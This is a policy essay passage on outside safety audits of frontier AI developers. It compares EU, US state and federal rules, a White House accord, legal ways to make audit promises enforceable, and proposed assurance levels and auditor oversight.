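Some might object instead to the third party that assigns auditors. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry that the interests of public members at the US brokerage industry's self-regulator can shift over time, even though they outnumber industry members. Government assignment has a weakness too, since the Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies. A lottery would leave less room for favouritism. The assigning body could publish the list of qualified auditors, commit to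 a public source of random numbers that nobody can predict, and let anyone check the draw.

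## What do laws and government agreements require?

No US law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier AI developer to let an outside auditor check its safety practices. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require them nationwide. In Europe, companies that signed a voluntary code have agreed to outside evaluations, with exceptions. Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the developer publishes the audit report, so an auditor would still need a contract that lets it publish on its own.

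| Instrument and status | Outside audit | Who receives it | What the public gets | Permitted redactions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, in use | Evaluation of each risky model, with two exceptions | The EU's AI Office | A summary, where needed to manage serious risks | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | None under the Code; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million under the AI Act |
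| California SB 53: in force | None | – | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal duties | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed September 2026 | None, but rules for auditors | – | A register of auditors | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act: signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Probably none | – | Safety framework and model reports | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
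| Illinois SB 315: signed July 2026 | Yearly from 2028 | State emergency agency and attorney general | Summary and redacted report | Allowed | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act: bill | Yearly, plus reports every six months on the largest developers | Commerce Department and attorneys general | Summary and redacted report | Trade secrets, security, safety mechanisms and others | $1 million per day |
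| White House Accord: voluntary | Yes, with no set frequency | A committee of the company's board | Nothing required | – | None |

### Europe's voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. *AI Audits*, a legal memo from 2025, explains that the Act doesn't itself require outside audits of these models. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators.

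Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. They are also exempt if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one.

The second exception is reasonable when there are so few specialists, but it could reward a developer for offering bad terms. If a developer offers four days of testing and insists on an approval right, the stricter auditors may all refuse, and the developer can then report that its search failed. The AI Office should ask what terms the developer offered.

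The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there are none. This duty is subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so a restrictive audit contract could keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office. The European Commission can still demand documents or appoint its own experts. It has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and one with €50 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to €1.5 billion. These fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that skipped an outside evaluation could still argue that it had met the Act's requirements in some other way.

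### California, New York and Illinois

Early drafts of California's SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030. According to *AI Audits*, an amendment on September 2, 2025, removed that requirement, weeks before the bill became law. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarise their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Readers therefore learn whether there was an outside evaluation, which makes a missing result more suspicious, but they don't get the evaluator's own report. When a developer redacts one of these documents, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years.

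California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that the state can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes a compulsory register, due to start in 2029, and a voluntary licence for "independent verification organizations". Developers have some reason to get an audit, because it may help limit their legal liability.

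The rules on independence are stricter than the AEF-1 checklist in some ways. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the past 12 months. They also can't take an audit if a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This could well cover a researcher with a job offer from the company. But the rules apply only to audits of controls a company needs to comply with state law, so many tests of what a model can do would probably fall outside them.

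Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that on September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of both laws and asked experts for recommendations within two months. The proposals included placing a verifier inside each frontier company and having outsiders check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies must file. These are ideas for changing state law, and the order doesn't impose them on developers.

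Accounts differ on whether New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the act requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. The memo *AI Audits* reports that lawmakers dropped the audit requirement from the bill. The memo is more likely to be right, because the bill the legislature passed had no such requirement and the governor's later changes mostly brought it closer to California's law.

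Illinois has the first state law that requires a yearly audit. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state. The same article describes the state's copy as redacted, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes it as complete. The difference matters because an official with only the redacted text can't tell whether the redactions were fair.

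The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, so a developer could delay publication by arguing over drafts. A developer with a weak framework could also pass easily, because the audit mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would deal with that last problem for the largest companies. It hasn't become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

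The bill has two levels of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, and report at least every six months.

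The verifier would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This requirement resembles the regulator's copy in the model contract, but it would not prevent the verifier from showing the developer an earlier draft. The report would have to describe any important limits on scope or access. If the verifier later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report.

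The licensing rules also give the verifier a reason to be blunt. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. A verifier that had softened the finding would lose this defence. However, people harmed by the model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

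The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security and privacy. Several of these grounds are very broad. For example, a developer could try to redact a finding that a monitor missed a third of test attacks, because the finding concerns a risk-prevention mechanism. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, and federal officials or participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review one. The bill doesn't give the verifier the right to request a review, though the verifier would be best placed to notice an unfair redaction.

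The bill is less clear about which version of the yearly audit report the department gets. One clause requires the developer to send the department a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to settle which one the department receives.

Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. In the earlier example, where hiding a finding was worth $50 million to a developer, fines at that rate would equal the gain after 50 days. In Illinois, the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million. But the FDA's record with clinical trials suggests that a large maximum fine may not deter anyone.

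### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside assessment and board oversight.

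The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's terms, under which each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish a report or send one to the government.

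Trump called the White House's safety agreement with major AI developers "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must form an internal safety team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they must have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The roadmap is the only one of these that a company has to announce. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor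 on December 31, keep every report private, and still meet the deadline.

Executives at audit firms want more detailed rules. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

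Both have a commercial interest in this. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, and strict entry requirements could protect established firms from newer competitors, including nonprofits that know more about AI. Their criticism is still correct, because the accord would let a developer hire a firm to audit controls that the firm had helped design.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House also had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. If a developer announces that its model passed, customers won't know what the model had to do to pass.

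### When a public promise becomes enforceable

A company can turn a voluntary promise into a legal risk by repeating it to customers or investors. The accord alone probably gives customers no grounds to sue. But a developer might advertise that an independent auditor reviews every model and that the developer publishes all the auditor's conclusions. If the developer is withholding a bad report at the time, the advertisement is false.

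The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and it has often done so over privacy promises. Facebook settled charges of deceiving its users in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The delay illustrates the main weakness of FTC enforcement, which is that the agency usually can't impose a fine for a first deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of getting money back for customers through the courts.

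The FTC may not be eager to bring such a case either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the administration's AI task force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), and Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

State consumer law is a more likely route. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions at its suppliers' factories could count as advertising, so a Californian could sue over alleged falsehoods in it. But in 2004 the state's voters limited such private lawsuits to people who had lost money or property. A hospital that paid for a model because of a false claim about its audits might qualify, but someone whom the model merely put at risk would not.

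California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A similar ban takes effect in Illinois on January 1, 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to National Law Review.

SB 53 also gives developers a simple way to make a reporting rule binding. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a breach. A developer could write into its framework that its auditor will publish the main conclusions within 21 days. It could later change the framework, but it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The fine is small for a company of this size, but readers could at least see if and when the developer dropped the rule.

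Investors have stronger remedies in some cases. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. If a company's public offering document contains a false statement about something important to investors, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. In most other securities fraud cases, they have to prove intent or recklessness.

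Even a statement of opinion can mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful, although its lawyers have said otherwise. A developer that tells investors it believes its safeguards work, after its auditor concluded that they don't, could be misleading them in the same way.

A developer that never mentions an audit takes much less legal risk than one that mentions only the good parts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the court held that investors can't use the main antifraud rule to sue over a pure omission, where a company leaves out a fact but says nothing that the omission makes misleading. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague aspirations. Because "we aim to publish our auditors' findings" is much harder to prove false than "we have published every finding," a careful lawyer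 will recommend the vaguer wording. The threat of lawsuits can therefore lead companies to promise less.

Investors also need to show a financial loss. If a company hides a finding about biological weapons and its share price never falls, they have little to claim, no matter how much danger the public was in.

Sending audit reports to the board may give directors a legal reason to act on them, though not to publish them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors who allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and their directors would have trouble arguing that they didn't know about a problem if they had received an alarming audit and done nothing.

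### Assurance Levels and an overseer for auditors

The word "audit" in a law or a promise can mean a few weeks of sending prompts to a model or several years of access to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks; testing of one system and limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
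| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that assume the company may be lying | Completely new ways of cheating; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

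They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and the top two levels would not be feasible before 2027, if at all.

At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company tells it on trust and can draw only weak conclusions about the company as a whole. If a developer has a well-guarded public model and a riskier one that only its staff use, an accurate audit of the public model could still mislead readers about the company. The White House Accord doesn't specify a level, so an AAL-1 audit, or something weaker, might satisfy it. If each report had to state its level, the hospital in the earlier example would at least know how far it could rely on a favourable conclusion.

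Brundage and colleagues also want someone to oversee the auditors. Auditors would need accreditation for audits at AAL-2 and above. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audits. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting certain jobs. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records.

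An overseer like this could catch softened findings that a redaction statement doesn't reveal, provided it also saw the auditor's working papers and early drafts. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much of this role, including the power to revoke licences. California's register is a lighter form of oversight. Either would have to recruit expert staff from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors and developers.

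### Should the terms stay voluntary?

The technology group TechNet opposed the Illinois audit rule because it would require private auditors "to make highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News). The worry is fair because two competent teams can get very different results from the same model. A mandate would also create demand for audits before there are enough good auditors, and less competent firms might fill the gap. *AI Audits* describes another complaint from developers, that each state has its own definitions and deadlines, but the memo also shows how a company could satisfy several sets of rules with the same documents.

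Voluntary agreements can also go further than the law. No statute described here would have given METR six desks at Anthropic or the right to question redactions in public. If lawmakers set a low minimum, developers might stop exceeding it. A badly designed duty to disclose can also discourage testing, as the theory of disclosure predicts.

The argument for a mandate is that developers can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when it starts to harm their interests. OpenAI's November programme gave its assessors much less access than Sam Altman had promised in September, and nobody could make the company provide more. A law fixes the reporting rule before the results are known, and the developer and auditor can't agree to drop it afterwards. It also makes a missing report informative, because everyone knows there should have been an audit. Under a law, a developer that accepts a tough audit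 doesn't have to worry that a rival will refuse one.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. At $1 million each, two AAL-2 audits a year would cost $6 million over three years, or 0.06% of the AI spending that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top category. The shortage of auditors is a much stronger objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

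A law could also let the auditor choose its methods but require it to send the full report to a regulator, publish its main conclusion by a fixed date and disclose any important redactions. This would avoid writing today's tests into law, and it would reduce the subjectivity problem, since readers could see who made each judgement and on what basis. *AI Audits* suggests a lighter baseline for states or Congress, in which regulators could require an outside evaluation only after certain events, such as a safety incident or a major upgrade in a model's capabilities.

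How well any of these rules worked would depend on the agency carrying it out. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require federal testers to evaluate each model before release, but would let the developer release the model if the testers missed their deadline. If the agency had too few testers, developers could wait for the deadline to pass and release models before their evaluations were finished.
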